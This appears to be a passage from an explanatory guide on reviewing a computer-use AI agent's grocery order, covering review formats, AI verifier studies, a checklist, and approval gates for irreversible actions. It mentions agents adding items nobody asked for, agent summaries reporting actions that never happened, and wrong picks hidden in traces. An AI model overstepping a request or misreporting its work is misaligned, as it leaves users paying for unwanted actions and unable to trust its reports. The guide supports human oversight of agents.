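| Format | Speed | What it can hide |
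|---|---|---|
| Summary | A few seconds | Actions that never happened, conditions the agent forgot, extra changes |
| Source links | Quick to open, slow if the user has to set the filters again | The agent's searches and filters, a wrong choice on the right page |
| Full trace | Slow | A single mistake among many routine steps, a written entry that doesn't match the page |
| Replay of screenshots | Slow, unless the user knows where to look | The agent's reasons, anything outside or between the screenshots |
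| Interactive evidence | About 40 seconds faster than source links in the HANSEL study | Abandoned searches, pages the system failed to select, changes made elsewhere |

The summary is fine for deciding where to look first, and the full trace is best for investigating a particular suspicion. A reviewer can still miss the mistake after reading the whole trace. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had people judge 106 recorded runs and then showed them an AI verifier's verdicts and reasons. The reviewers changed 34 of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure.

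One of those runs involved finding the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted the cars by price, but its choice wasn't the cheapest in the results. The reviewer had trusted that choice because the setup was correct. Some reviewers may have deferred to the AI, but this one also described checking the screenshots of another run and finding no evidence for the agent's answer.

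The verifier approved only 1% of the failed runs in one set and 8% in another, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. It would be more useful for pointing a shopper to suspicious items than for deciding whether to accept the order.

### A three-minute review of the grocery order

The earlier calculations allowed three minutes for checking the cart. The shopper might divide them like this:

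1. **Restate the constraints (20 seconds).** Before reading the agent's report, the shopper goes back to the original list and picks out what matters most, such as the branch, the $120 limit and any allergies. Rosset and colleagues' verifier similarly sets its criteria before it sees the run. In early versions, one model set and applied the criteria together, and it tended to choose criteria that fitted what the agent had done.
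2. **Check the order on the shop's own page (90 seconds).** The shopper reloads the cart, or opens it on a phone, and compares every product, size and quantity with the list. That allows about four seconds per item. Reloading helps because a page can show a change that the site hasn't saved.
3. **Look for side effects (30 seconds).** These might include duplicates, a new subscription, or a different pick-up branch. If the agent had access to email, the sent folder needs a look too.
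4. **Look for what the agent never examined (20 seconds).** The shopper picks an item that the agent reported as unavailable and searches for it. The agent may have tried only one brand or looked only at the first few results.
5. **Sample the trace (20 seconds).** The shopper opens the entries for one or two surprising choices, such as an unusually expensive cheese, and compares them with the screenshots.

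Side effects need a separate check because a shopping list doesn't include everything the agent shouldn't do. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to compare delivery options for a car part but also added the part to the cart. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests looking for causes such as picking the wrong item, doing more than the user asked, or acting before finding out what an unclear instruction meant.

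Checking random entries in the trace is a poor way to find a single wrong item. If one of the 23 items is wrong, checking two random entries would find it only about 9% of the time. If the agent made the same mistake with six items, the chance of finding at least one rises to 46%. The shopper should therefore check every item in the cart but open the trace only for the suspicious ones.

If the agent fixes a mistake, the user should check the fix too. The reviewers in *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from their errors, asked whether the wrong details were now correct, whether the user had agreed to the fix, and whether the agent had made any other change without permission. For example, a shopper who asks the agent to remove the extra eggs should check that the milk is still in the cart.

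For questions such as the aquarium one, the shopper can check the official price page instead of the cart. They should write down who is visiting, on which days, and where the visitors live, and then look up the deciding price themselves.

Some short tasks, such as buying only taco shells, are probably quicker to do by hand than to delegate and review. On Yin and colleagues' unmodified sites, people took a median of 76 seconds to do a task by hand on their first attempt. Successful reviews with HANSEL took 130 seconds on average, though the tasks were different.

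### When review comes too late

This assumes that the shopper can still change the order. If the agent has already paid, the shop may have started packing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes restoring a system to an earlier state from dealing with the consequences that remain. For example, a shopper who cancels a wrong order on the morning of a dinner party may get the money back but will still have nothing to cook.

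Magentic-UI has the user approve irreversible actions before the agent takes them. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so it needs approval. Scrolling never is, so it doesn't. Clicking a button may be, because a click can add milk to a cart or place the order, so a second AI model decides whether a particular click needs approval.

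There are also ways to leave time for a review after the agent has finished:

| Arrangement | How it works | What happens if the user forgets to review |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent prepares an order or message and leaves the last step to the user | Nothing goes out, but the shopper may lose the pick-up time |
| Holding period | The software waits for a set time before sending, and the user can stop it | The mistake goes through |
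| Cancellation window | The shop takes the order but allows free cancellation until a deadline | The mistake goes through, and the shopper has to pay for it |

A draft is the safest of these options for anything expensive or personal, because forgetting about it does the least harm. Holding periods and cancellation windows suit tasks that need to happen on time even if the user is busy, as long as an occasional mistake is acceptable.

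Software can create a draft even on a site that doesn't offer one. *ClawBench* (2026) tests agents on live websites, where completing a task might mean making a real purchase. For each task, people first identify the last browser request that would have an irreversible effect, and the software blocks it before it reaches the site. A consumer product could hold that request until the user reviews the order. But someone would have to identify the right request on every site, and the agent's earlier changes would already have taken effect. Prices and stock could also change while the request waited.

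A cancellation window is useful only if the user is back before it closes. If the agent orders the groceries at 2 pm, a one-hour window will have closed by the time the shopper gets home at 6 pm. The shopper should set a reminder when starting the run and check the shop's terms first, because free cancellation may end as soon as someone starts packing the order.

The user can also ask for a version of the task that is easier to undo. An agent clearing out an inbox can move old messages to a folder instead of deleting them, and the user can look through the folder the next day. Buying a non-refundable flight has no such version, so the user should check the dates and names before the agent buys it.
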